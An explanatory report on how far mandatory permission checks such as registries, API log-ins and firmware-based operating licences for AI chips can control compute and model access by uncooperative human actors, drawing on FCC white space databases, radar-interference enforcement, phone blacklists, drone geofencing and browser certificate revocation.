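# Whether mandatory permission checks can control AI compute and model access by uncooperative actors

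## What a permission check does and when it binds

A permission check is a step at which a supplier, a regulator or a machine acting for them approves or refuses a request to operate, buy, rent or log in. Governments and companies already apply such checks to the chips and models behind artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have proposed more of them. A data centre operator may ask a company that wants to rent a thousand chips for a month for its name and its owners. A programmer logs in to an account before sending a question to a model. Under one proposal, a chip would have to obtain a licence before it runs at full speed. A user who expects a refusal may lie, borrow someone else's approval, tamper with the equipment or never ask. How far a check can limit such an uncooperative actor depends on where the refusal takes effect and on how many other ways the actor has to get the same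 thing.

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. The processing power these chips supply is usually called "compute". *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, adds up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. By January 2026 the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, and the chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

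Data centres are buildings that house these chips by the thousand, with the networking, power and cooling they need. Some owners use the chips themselves, and others rent them out as a cloud service. Developers of leading models often rent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used in early 2026.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the outputs are good. A developer can keep the file of finished weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), or it can publish the file as open weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model without permission.

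Regulators are interested in chips because chips are harder to pass around than files. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect, and that a supplier can withhold a physical object far more easily than data, an algorithm or a trained model. It acknowledges that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there.

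### One request from start to finish

*Zero Trust Architecture*, a design guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an access request into parts that also fit AI compute. Suppose a firm asks to rent a thousand chips. It first identifies itself with a name, an address and some proof, such as company papers or a cryptographic key. The provider then looks the firm up in a registry, a maintained record of who or what may operate, where and within what limits. A component NIST calls the policy engine makes the decision by applying the rules to the record and to other inputs, such as the state of the requesting device or reports of recent attacks, and logs the result. A separate component, the enforcement point, then opens the connection or keeps it shut, and can close it later, for instance when a session times out.

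The check fails if any one of these steps fails. A firm can get past an accurate registry by giving a false name, and it can still get the chips after a correct refusal if nobody enforces the refusal.

A permission check also has no control over what happens past the enforcement point. NIST compares it to airport security, where everyone in the boarding area is treated as trusted after passing the checkpoint. The check "cannot apply additional policies beyond its location in the flow of traffic". NIST therefore recommends placing the checkpoint as close to the resource as possible and making a new access decision for each session. By that standard, a check at the sale of a chip is weak because it does not control who holds the chip a year later. A check at each log-in to a model is stronger, though it does not control what the customer does with the answers.

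NIST wrote its scheme for organisations dealing with their own staff and partners, and notes that an organisation cannot impose internal policies on customers or general internet users. Sellers of chips, computing time and model access, however, deal mostly with outsiders.

### Refusal by the client and refusal by the resource

The client is the device, program or person that must request permission. A refusal can take effect in the client itself or in the resource the client needs.

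MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains why the client is a worse place for a check than the server. In its example, a server accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change a customer's address. The customer's program sends the address change only after a successful log-in, and the server relies on it to do so. Anyone who alters the program can skip the log-in and still change the address. MITRE's remedy is to repeat on the server every check that the client performs. A 2022 study of industrial control equipment from ten manufacturers reported 56 vulnerabilities, and several of the manufacturers had left authentication to the client. MITRE still considers client-side checks useful for catching honest mistakes and for detecting attacks, since a request that an unaltered client would have blocked may be part of one.

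Access to a model through an API is resource-side. The weights are on the provider's machines, so a customer gains nothing by rewriting their own software. An operating licence inside a chip is client-side. The licence is a signed, expiring authorisation that the chip must hold to run at full capacity. The rule that certain radios must look up free channels in a database before they transmit is also client-side, because a radio that skips the lookup can still transmit. MITRE's remedy of repeating the check on a server is mostly unavailable for chips, because the buyer has both the client and the resource in the same device. Designers have to make the hardware resist tampering by its owner, which is much harder.

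### Conditions for a check that binds

Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access to the machine. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do.

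Anderson attached three conditions:

- The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can make it approve anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

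The report applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. A hardware register checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But this check was not always invoked, because programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory limit suspended. The whole operating system could not serve as the check either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had broken into the system several times, which showed that it had flaws. Anderson put little weight on failed break-in attempts, however, because they leave a system's security unknown. The same caution applies to any AI permission check trusted mainly because nobody has publicly beaten it.

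Anderson's reference monitor rests on the assumptions that the system identifies every user correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, and that the communication lines are safe. For AI compute, those assumptions are a large part of the problem, since the chip may be in the buyer's own building and the customer may be a stranger known only through documents.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of the two most relevant here, complete mediation, requires a check of authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also calls for caution about reusing the results of earlier checks, because if a provider relies on last month's approval, a firm that has since lost its permission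 keeps its access.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Errors in such a system tend to shut out legitimate users, who complain, whereas errors in a system that lists exclusions tend to let someone in without anyone noticing. For example, a rule that anyone may buy chips except the companies on a blacklist lets a newly founded company buy them because it isn't on the list yet. A similar choice arises when a request gets no answer, perhaps because the network is down. A check that fails closed refuses the request, even if the user is honest, while one that fails open allows it, so anyone who can cut the connection can get access.

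Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around an object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. For AI, the wall must be a provider's sole possession of the weights, its control of the data centre, or hardware that its owner cannot readily modify.

### Four ways round a check

Uncooperative behaviour takes four basic forms, and one scheme can combine several of them. For example, a front company that rents chips and passes them on to a barred customer both gives false information and lets someone else use its permission.

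| Bypass | What happens | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Giving false information | The check runs, but on untrue facts, such as a masked location or an invented purpose | Identification |
| Using another's permission | A barred actor works through an approved person's account, licence or company | The link between the holder of the permission and the actual user |
| Disabling the check | Someone alters the client or the enforcement point so that a refusal has no effect | Tamper-proofing |
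| Taking a route with no check | The actor turns to a supplier, device or model for which nobody requires approval | Complete mediation |

Better cryptography does little to stop people from using permissions borrowed from someone else. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that is accepted as proof that whoever presents it may have access, but its holder can still give it to another person.

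Whether a bypass is worth the trouble depends on who is attempting it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get round a mechanism its work factor, and they compare it with the attacker's resources. Four-letter passwords can hold off a person typing guesses, because there are 26⁴ = 456,976 of them, but a machine that tries a million a second can test them all in less than half a second. Opportunists, such as students or small firms, try whatever is cheap and quick, and give up if nothing cheap and quick works. Organised businesses, such as smugglers and account resellers, can afford front companies and forged papers because they recover the cost from many customers. States can pay for laboratory attacks on hardware, shelter smugglers, or build their own data centres. Once a business sells a bypass as a product, opportunists can buy it.

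Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. He argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than absolutely tamper-proof. Saltzer and Schroeder considered recording break-ins instead of preventing them, but doubted that this would work in computers because a clever intruder can erase the traces. Physical tampering with a chip may leave marks that are harder to erase, which supports Ansari's view, but only if an inspector can examine the chip.

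### How much leaks

Let coverage, c, be the share of prohibited attempts whose route passes through the check at all, and let d be the share of those that the check refuses. Leakage, the share of prohibited attempts that succeed, is then

L = 1 − c × d

Suppose 90% of prohibited attempts meet a working check (c = 0.90) and the check stops 99% of those (d = 0.99). Of 100 prohibited attempts, 10 never meet the check and it misses 0.9 of the other 90, so 10.9% get through. Even with a perfect check (d = 1), 10% would get through. Raising coverage to 0.95 with d still at 0.99 would cut leakage to about 6%, so in this example improving coverage helps more than perfecting the check. False information and borrowed permission lower d, while unchecked routes and disabled checks lower c because those attempts never pass through a working check.

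If the concern is computing power, attempts need to be weighted by size, because one diverted cluster of 10,000 chips provides more computing power than a great many single cards. The variable d also has to describe an actor's final outcome after retries. If each request had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, an actor who made 100 requests would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

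The formula treats c and d as separate numbers, but people react to refusals. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured this reaction to the age-verification laws that 25 US states have passed since 2023 for pornography sites. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from most of those states, while two big rivals ignored the laws. Using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, the paper compared states before and after the blocks with states that had none. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on the blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which mask a user's location. Ten moved to other sites without a check, and 10 stopped.

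Coverage began at 0.5 and fell to 0.4 as users moved. The block stopped 10 of the 40 hours still aimed at a blocking site, so d was 0.25 and leakage was 1 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 90%. If nobody had reacted, leakage would have been 50%. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* found the same movement in search data. Within three months, searches for a major site that complied fell by about 51%, while searches for one that did not rose by 48.1%. The real drop was probably smaller, because search data assign people to states by internet address and miss anyone using a VPN, as Brown and colleagues point out.

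These figures only partly apply to AI. The panel consisted of adults, whom the laws did not aim to stop, and it missed private browsing. Users had little reason to fear punishment and could switch to a rival site with one click. A barred customer seeking a thousand chips has far fewer alternative suppliers, while someone seeking a chatbot account is in a position closer to that of the website visitors.

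A stricter check can increase leakage, because tightening reduces leakage only if the product c × d rises. Suppose a supplier raises d from 0.80 to 0.99, and the extra refusals send enough business to unchecked sellers to lower coverage from 0.90 to 0.70. Leakage then rises from 28% to about 31%. These numbers are invented, but the effect can occur whenever a business finds it worthwhile to serve the people the check turns away.

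Ownership gives a rough idea of how much AI compute permission checks could cover. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If all five ran a flawless check on every use of their chips, and prohibited attempts were spread evenly over the world's compute, 29% of those attempts would still get through. In practice, uncooperative actors would try other owners first, which would push coverage below 71%, although many of those owners need their own chips and have none to rent out. Epoch AI's figures for China also leave out smuggled chips, which have already got past one check.

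## Registries that devices must consult, and devices that never ask

Much television spectrum is idle because a channel that carries a station in one city is often empty a hundred kilometres away. Radio engineers call these gaps white spaces. Since 2008 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio, has allowed transmitters without individual licences to use them. The FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Device Operations in the Television Bands* (2023) describes how small internet providers use white space radios to reach rural homes, schools and libraries.

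The FCC requires nearly all white space radios to consult a registry, the white space database, before they transmit, because a transmitter on the wrong channel could spoil television reception or drown out a wireless microphone. Private companies run the database with the FCC's approval. The current operator, Emergent Solutions, took it over from RED Technologies, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Transfer of Ownership and Administration* (2026).

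### How a radio gets permission

The online edition of US federal regulations, the eCFR, contains the current rules for the radios, and the eCFR's *White space database* covers the registry. For a fixed radio, such as a broadband transmitter on a mast, a request goes through these steps:

1. The radio finds its position with a built-in receiver, usually GPS, and estimates how far off the reading could be. If the receiver gets no signal, an approved external one can supply the coordinates over a secure connection. The owner may not type them in.
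2. It sends the database its coordinates, its antenna height, its serial number and its FCC identifier, which shows what certified equipment it is. The registration also gives the owner's name and a contact person's address, email and phone number.
3. The database looks up the identifier in the FCC's list of certified equipment and refuses to serve a radio that is not on it.
4. The database works out which channels are free at that spot and returns a list, with a maximum power for each channel.
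5. The radio transmits within those limits, and asks again at set intervals. If a channel disappears from the list, the radio must leave it immediately.

The radio may not transmit without a list. The only exception is a new fixed radio with no internet connection of its own, which may send a signal to another fixed radio to reach the database through it.

The database needs a radio's coordinates because the rules it applies are based on distance. A 4-watt fixed radio whose antenna stands 10 to 30 metres above the average terrain must stay at least 11.1 kilometres outside the protected area of a television station on the same channel. The same radio must stay at least one kilometre from a registered wireless microphone.

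Portable and vehicle-mounted radios need more frequent checks because they move. A radio on a vehicle operates inside a boundary set beforehand through the database, and must stop operating if it comes within 1.9 kilometres of the edge. The simplest portable radios cannot find their own position and depend on a nearby radio that can.

| Radio in the television bands | Checks its position | Checks its permission | Stops without an answer |
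|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | At installation, after a move and at least once a day | Every 60 minutes | 120 minutes after last contact |
| Portable, finds its own position | Every 60 seconds | Every 60 minutes, and after moving 100 metres | 120 minutes after last contact |
| On a vehicle | Every 60 seconds | Every 60 minutes | 120 minutes after last contact |
| Portable, depends on another radio | Does not | Every 60 seconds, through the other radio | Immediately after a missed check |
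| Narrowband, for sensors and meters | Depends on type | Every 24 hours | 24 hours after last contact |

Outside the television bands, fixed and portable radios check a registry once a day. A radio that fails to make contact one day may keep running until 11:59 p.m. the next day.

### Silence as a refusal

The FCC's *Interference avoidance methods* (2018) records that this looser daily rule once applied in the television bands too. It worked for television stations, which seldom change channel or location, but not for news crews, who may need a clear channel for their wireless microphones within minutes of arriving at a fire.

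In 2015 the FCC tried to solve this by requiring the database to push a notice to nearby radios within 20 minutes of a crew registering a microphone. Google and the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which represents television and radio stations, both asked the FCC to reconsider. *Unlicensed Operations in the Television Bands, Repurposed 600 MHz Band* (2022), a later FCC order published in the Federal Register, describes their objections. Google pointed out that a radio can receive a pushed message only if it keeps a connection open or checks the database very often, and that either would drain its battery. NAB feared that a firewall would block the message and the radio would keep transmitting.

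NAB's worry exposes a weakness in any permission that lasts until somebody cancels it. If the cancellation doesn't reach the client, the client keeps operating, and an uncooperative owner can block it deliberately. A permission that expires unless the client renews it avoids this problem, because a client that cuts itself off can't renew its permission.

The push rule never took effect. By late 2016 no manufacturer had certified a radio that could meet it, and every approved white space radio would have had to stop operating by December 23. The FCC issued a waiver on December 22 and then extended it for more than five years. In 2022 it dropped the rule and required hourly checks instead. NAB had asked for checks every 20 minutes, which Google said would multiply each radio's daily requests by 72. The FCC chose 60 minutes to save battery life and network traffic, and allowed a second hour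 so a short outage would not take a rural provider off the air.

These choices determine how long a radio can keep using a permission after it has been withdrawn. A news crew's registration may take ten minutes to reach every database, and a radio may not check again for almost an hour after that, for a total delay of about 70 minutes. If the radio has lost its connection, the delay could be a little over two hours. The FCC put the maximum under the old rule at 48 hours.

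Hourly renewal also lets the regulator shut down a particular radio. The FCC can order the database to stop sending channel lists to that radio, and a radio that works as designed then stops transmitting at its next check. The FCC has a less precise method for radios on vehicles. The database shows which of them are operating inside a boundary, but not exactly where each one is, so the FCC said in 2023 that it could cut off all of them in an area where interference had occurred, including those that hadn't caused it.

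### What makes the radios ask

Certification before sale accounts for much of the compliance with the database check. A manufacturer must get a white space radio approved before anyone may import or market it in the United States, according to the FCC's guide for small businesses, *White Space Devices and Unlicensed Wireless Microphones* (2016). An approved radio comes with the check built into its software, so its owner complies by switching it on and would have to go to some trouble to avoid the check.

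The rules also require security measures that stop a radio from accepting channel lists from an unapproved database and stop unauthorised people from reconfiguring it. The manufacturer's application has to contain a "high level operational description" of how the radio protects its exchanges with the database, which is much less than the complete testing that Anderson asked for in his reference monitor. Owners can also install new software on many of the radios, and the FCC expected such updates to move radios already in use from daily to hourly checks. An update can therefore strengthen the check after sale, but someone who gets past the security measures could also install one that removes it.

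The database had few users, and many had their own reasons to cooperate. In 2015 it listed 551 fixed radios, registered by fewer than 100 parties, including regional telephone companies, universities, towns and libraries. Each radio cost well over $1,000. An internet provider with a mast and paying customers is easy to find and has a business to lose. It also benefits from checking the database, because an empty channel gives better service than one a television station is using. Even under these favorable conditions, the database soon filled up with false information.

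### Radios that asked and lied

NAB petitioned the FCC in 2015 to shut the databases down, or at least to clean up the entries and certify them, according to TV Technology's *NAB Petitions FCC to Shut Down White Space Database*. At the time, the FCC let a "professional installer" enter a fixed radio's coordinates by hand but had not defined the term. NAB's general counsel, Rick Kaplan, said anyone could become one by installing a radio. A user could therefore enter a location in Idaho and transmit in New York.

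NAB had checked the registry repeatedly over the previous year. At various points, it said, more than a third of the fixed radios had obviously wrong locations, including empty fields, a single-family home and foreign countries. Some contact details were also obviously wrong, with four radios registered to "John Q. Public" and one to "Jane Doe" of "None, None."

The one-third figure came from NAB, a trade body that had opposed the FCC's approach from the start, and it measures bad records, not the interference they caused. Some of the entries may have been mistakes or tests, and NAB itself blamed "error or mischief". The cause matters little for control, because either way the database calculated correctly but gave permission for a place where the radio was not. If the radio then interfered with a station, nobody could use the false contact details to reach its operator.

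The FCC told a reporter that it knew of the problem and was working to correct it. NAB replied that it had raised the problem the previous August and that the FCC had since gotten some entries corrected, but that nothing prevented new false ones. NAB wanted a positioning receiver in every radio, which it estimated would cost a few dollars each, and wanted the companies running the databases to be liable for plainly false entries.

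In 2019, four years after the petition, the FCC adopted the main technical remedy. It abolished the professional installer's option and required every fixed radio to include a means of finding its own position, check its coordinates at least once a day, and report them to the database. Faking a location now requires altering the radio or feeding it false satellite signals, which takes far more skill than typing in a false one.

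Other entries are still self-reported. The installer or operator may supply the antenna height, and a lower antenna qualifies for more channels. At 4 watts, the required distance from a station's protected area falls from 11.1 kilometres to 4 kilometres for an antenna less than 3 metres above the average terrain. The database must verify the equipment identifier, but the rules leave the owner's name and contact details to the party responsible for the radio. Someone would give a false name mainly to avoid being found afterwards, since it doesn't qualify the device for better channels.

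A registry can also be wrong even if nobody deliberately submits false information. In 2018 the FCC approved a new database from the British company Nominet after its own tests and a 45-day public trial. NAB then reported that the database had incorrect channel information for hundreds of television stations. At more than three-quarters of the 26 locations NAB examined, the database offered at least one channel that should have been off limits. Nominet was the first to import station data from a new FCC licensing system, and it had apparently left some of its corrections out of the version it released. It fixed the errors within days of the complaint. Until then, the database could have allowed a radio that followed the rules to interfere with television broadcasts. The mistake came to light because the broadcasters had a strong interest in checking.

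### Transmitters that never ask

A database cannot block a radio that never contacts it. The best-documented American examples come from another part of the spectrum, around 5 gigahertz, where internet providers use outdoor equipment similar to Wi-Fi. Airports use some of the same frequencies for Terminal Doppler Weather Radar, which detects wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can cause a low-flying plane to crash. According to the FCC, these radars are at 45 major airports in the United States and Puerto Rico.

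Radios in this band check for radar themselves instead of consulting a registry. When a radio detects radar, it moves to another frequency, a function called dynamic frequency selection. If someone turns the function off, the radio transmits whether or not radar is present.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first reported interference in early 2009, soon after providers began using the equipment. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019), a history written for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, attributes most of the cases to two causes. Some operators had modified certified radios, with wrong settings or unapproved antennas, so the radios no longer responded to radar. Other radios failed to detect the radar. CommLawBlog's *Use of unlicensed transmitter on non-certified frequency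 brings fine for operation without a license* (2011) likewise mentions interference from equipment that complied with the rules.

The second cause means that some of the interference came from people who had done nothing wrong. Certification had tested the listening function in a laboratory, where conditions were easier than in the field. Sanders and colleagues also question several of the scheme's assumptions, including that operators would install the radios properly, that later software updates would leave the function intact, and that opening the band would not attract illegal equipment that lacked the function. Interference later reached tracking radars at rocket ranges on both coasts.

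Finding the transmitters took field work. The FCC's *Weather Radar Interference Enforcement* reports that joint investigations by the FCC, the FAA and the telecommunications agency traced much of the interference to outdoor wireless equipment. In San Juan, Puerto Rico, agents used direction-finding gear to follow a signal to an AT&T transmitter, which had no radar avoidance and was certified for other frequencies. AT&T denied that it was the source, but the agents had taken measurements in front of the transmitter in December 2010. The FCC fined AT&T $25,000, according to TV Technology's *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter*.

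In 2011, agents near Denver traced interference to a communications tower. They confirmed the source with an on/off test, which checks whether the interference stops when the suspected transmitter is turned off. The company responsible, Skybeam, received a $12,000 penalty, according to TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference*.

Fines did not always end the problem. Lung, in *Towerstream Cited for FAA Radar Interference*, reports that complaints about one provider, Towerstream, dated back to 2009 and continued through several warnings. The FCC eventually proposed a $202,000 penalty. Halm (2013), in *FCC Increases Penalties for Alleged Interference*, read its size as a sign that the agency meant to punish such cases more heavily.

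The FCC kept bringing new cases in San Juan. Its 2014 *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* proposed a $25,000 fine against an operator called CMARR. In 2019 the FCC proposed the same fine for each of three more providers, Boom Solutions, Integra Wireless and WinPR, which it accused of turning off the radar-avoidance feature. According to Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems*, the FCC said it could not impose a larger fine for the offence. News is my Business reported that two more San Juan companies faced $25,000 fines.

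Two of those cases show how slowly the penalties arrive. WinPR never answered the accusation, and the FCC confirmed its fine in a *Forfeiture Order* (2019). On November 6, 2018, FCC staff saw Boom Solutions running two radios with the function disabled. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) followed almost 16 months later. Boom asked for a lower fine because of its finances but sent no evidence. It had also fixed its radios, but the FCC does not lower fines for repairs made after it has intervened.

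All these operators were easy to catch compared with other uncooperative actors. They were registered businesses with equipment on fixed towers, and anyone with the right antenna could trace the steady signal it sent out. The interference also affected a federal agency, whose radar picked it up. Even so, at least six companies received fines or proposed fines for interfering with a single airport's radar in about a decade. Because the cases come from complaints, they don't show how many radios run with the function off where no radar is close enough to pick up the interference.

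A white space database would not have helped much with operators like these. It could have listed the registered radios near the airport, and fixed white space radios must broadcast their identity and coordinates, which makes compliant ones easy to trace. But someone willing to disable radar avoidance could also disable the database check and the identity signal.

### Phones, drones and browsers

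Other industries differ in where they enforce a refusal, and mobile phones are the strongest case for enforcing it at the resource the device needs, which here is the network. Each phone has a 15-digit identity number, the IMEI, separate from the number of its SIM card. When a phone tries to connect, the network can look up its IMEI in an equipment identity register and refuse service if the phone has been reported stolen. A thief can't get around the refusal by altering the phone's software, because the network operator owns the masts.

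The register's weak point is that it identifies a phone by its IMEI, and someone who can rewrite that number can copy one from a phone in good standing. In 2020 police in Meerut, India, found that more than 13,000 phones were using the same IMEI. A network can spot a number that appears in hundreds of places at once, but it can't tell from the number alone which phone is the original, and blocking them all would also cut off any legitimate owner. In 2002 Britain made it a crime to change a phone's IMEI, but that doesn't help the register detect a copy. Coverage is also limited, because a network abroad that does not use the same blacklist will connect a phone that British networks have blocked. Each operator decides what happens if its own register fails to respond, and refusing every phone would turn a fault in one database into a national outage.

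For about a decade DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, enforced flight restrictions on the drone itself, using built-in maps of airports, prisons and other sensitive places. Near a major airport the drone would not take off, or would stop at the boundary. Owners with a verified account could unlock some of the zones, and other companies sold modifications that removed the limits. Because the drone relied on its own map instead of checking with a server, it would fly into areas that the authorities had closed since the map was last updated.

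On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced these restrictions in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, a year after making a similar change in much of Europe. It argued that US law had never required the restrictions, that responsibility belongs with the pilot, and that authorities can find offenders through the identification signal newer drones broadcast. The decision shifted American policy from blocking flights to detecting offenders, and DJI could make it alone because the check had been voluntary.

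It is hard to say how much the restrictions improved safety. While they were in force, the FAA received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, though such reports are often unconfirmed and cover every make. Four days before the change, a drone flying in closed airspace over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane. The old system probably stopped careless pilots, but they are also the people most likely to obey a warning. It did not restrict pilots who had bought a modification to get around it or who flew another company's drone.

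For years, the certificate checks in most web browsers failed open. A certificate authority issues each secure website a certificate, a signed file that proves the site's identity, and revokes it if a criminal steals the site's secret key. Browsers could check with the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid, but most connected anyway if the server didn't answer, because browser makers did not want one company's broken server to make thousands of websites unreachable.

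That makes sense for an accidental outage. But exploiting a stolen key requires getting between a user and a website, and someone who can do that can usually block the query to the authority as well.

In a large 2015 study, Liu and colleagues found that authorities had revoked about 8% of the certificates websites were presenting, an unusually high share that followed a serious security flaw the year before. They tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Desktop browsers often did not check for revocation, and mobile browsers never did. Chrome relied mainly on a list of revoked certificates distributed by Google, which contained only 0.35% of all revocations.

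The industry has since moved towards relying on expiry. Certificates issued from March 2026 last at most 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. A browser can check the expiry date without contacting a server, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the connection. The FCC chose the same remedy when it gave up on push notifications, but with a period of two hours instead of weeks. A stolen key remains useful until the certificate expires, unless the browser receives notice of the theft some other way.

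| System | Where the refusal happens | When no answer arrives | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White space database | The radio | The radio stops, usually within two hours | False location, or altering the radio |
| Phone identity register | The network | The operator chooses | A copied identity, or a foreign network |
| DJI's restrictions before 2025 | The drone | The drone relies on its stored map | A modification, or another make |
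| Browser revocation check | The browser | Most browsers connect | Blocking the query |

### What a registry can do alone

A registry is good at coordinating people who want to follow the rules. Through a single exchange with the white space database, a rural provider can find out which of dozens of channels are free at a given location. No provider could work this out for itself at every location, with wireless microphones coming and going. The database can also withdraw permission from a radio that keeps checking in, and its records give investigators a list of where to look first.

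Controlling uncooperative users requires measures outside the registry. A positioning receiver made false locations harder to enter, certification kept radios without the check out of shops, and agents with antennas found radios that failed to avoid radar. Phone registers work because mobile networks can refuse to connect a phone. No operator can block access to the airwaves in the same way, so the FCC had to rely on radios to block their own transmissions and on fines when they did not.

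A registry of AI chips would resemble the white space database if buyers kept the chips in their own buildings, and the phone register if customers rented the chips from a provider that could refuse service. An owner who disabled the check on a private cluster would be harder to find than the operators in San Juan, because the cluster would not cause radar interference.

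## Operating licences built into AI chips

A company that buys AI chips and runs them in its own building doesn't need anyone's approval to switch them on. Export rules apply at the sale, and a chip works just as well after someone steals, resells or smuggles it. An operating licence would extend the check beyond the sale, because the chip would stop, or run at a small fraction of its speed, unless its owner kept renewing the licence.

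Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons. Through Intel On Demand, it sells server processors with some features locked and unlocks them for customers who pay. According to Ansari, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, cited this as a precedent for a scheme in which an unlicensed AI chip drops to 1% of its full performance. But Intel's customers could lose their contracts and warranties if they bypass the locks. A licence meant to stop smuggling has to work on owners who have neither, some of whom may have help from a government laboratory.

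### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a deliberately minimal version of the idea, called offline licensing. A manufacturer could add it to chips it has already sold by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and manages it. The licence is a small file, and the chip can check it without an internet connection. The process has five steps:

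1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, through a web portal or even by email. The regulator may also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it issues a licence for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of use. The regulator signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
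3. When the chip starts up, its firmware looks for a licence in memory. It uses the regulator's public key to confirm the signature. It also checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible amount, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
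5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. But a weather forecast and a prohibited training run use up the allowance at the same rate, so this kind of licence controls who may run a chip and for how long, but not what they use it for.

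Petrie would let the manufacturer deliver the licences through its existing servers but not decide whether to grant them, because refusing its own customers would be bad publicity.

### Silence stops the chip

In a location check, a server sends a signal to a chip and uses the reply time to work out how far away the chip could be. If the owner disconnects the chip, it can go on computing. The regulator knows only that the chip has stopped replying, and someone then has to go and look for it.

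A licensed chip that stops communicating will stop working once it has used up its allowance. The regulator can therefore shut down a chip by withholding its next licence, without having to find or contact it. The FCC relied on the same principle when it required white space radios to renew their permission every hour.

Petrie's licences, however, run out through use rather than on a set date, so an owner who expected a refusal could save up unused licences and keep operating for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving an attestation, a signed statement from the chip, that the earlier ones have been used up. A regulator could also put an expiry date in the licence, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back.

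A small allowance limits how long a stolen chip can run, but a large one protects honest owners if the regulator's office is slow or its website is down. Petrie suggests that chips store several licences at once so that work isn't interrupted.

The regulator may have to issue larger allowances because chips have limited memory for recording used licences. The safest place to record them is a set of microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and a chip had 60 left for a five-year life, the regulator could issue one licence a month. With 20 left, each licence would have to last three months, and a stolen chip could run for that long. Restarts also use up fuses, because in the simple design a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it powers down and then needs a new licence.

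### What the hardware needs

Petrie rates three hardware features as highly important:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Without this, an owner could load firmware that has no licence check in it.
- **Rollback protection.** The chip keeps a record of the oldest firmware version it may run, and that record can only move forward. Otherwise an owner could go back to genuine, signed firmware from before licensing began.
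- **Memory the owner can't rewrite.** The chip needs it to remember which licences it has used, or one licence would last forever. It also needs a permanent identity number, or one licence would work on thousands of chips. A chip without such memory for used licences could instead request a new licence every time it starts, with a random number in each request so that nobody can replay an old answer.

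Attestation, which Petrie ranks as less important, would let an owner prove that a chip has permanently moved to the new firmware. A second meter would make tampering with the first one harder, as long as the owner lost the remaining allowance if the two meters didn't match. Tamper-evident packaging would help inspectors.

Nvidia's product documents describe firmware verification and rollback protection on the H100, and Petrie infers from them that the chip also has some secure memory. He estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, which would allow licensing to begin within a year. He thinks licensing should be simpler to implement than the limit Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021 to make them worse at mining cryptocurrency, because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

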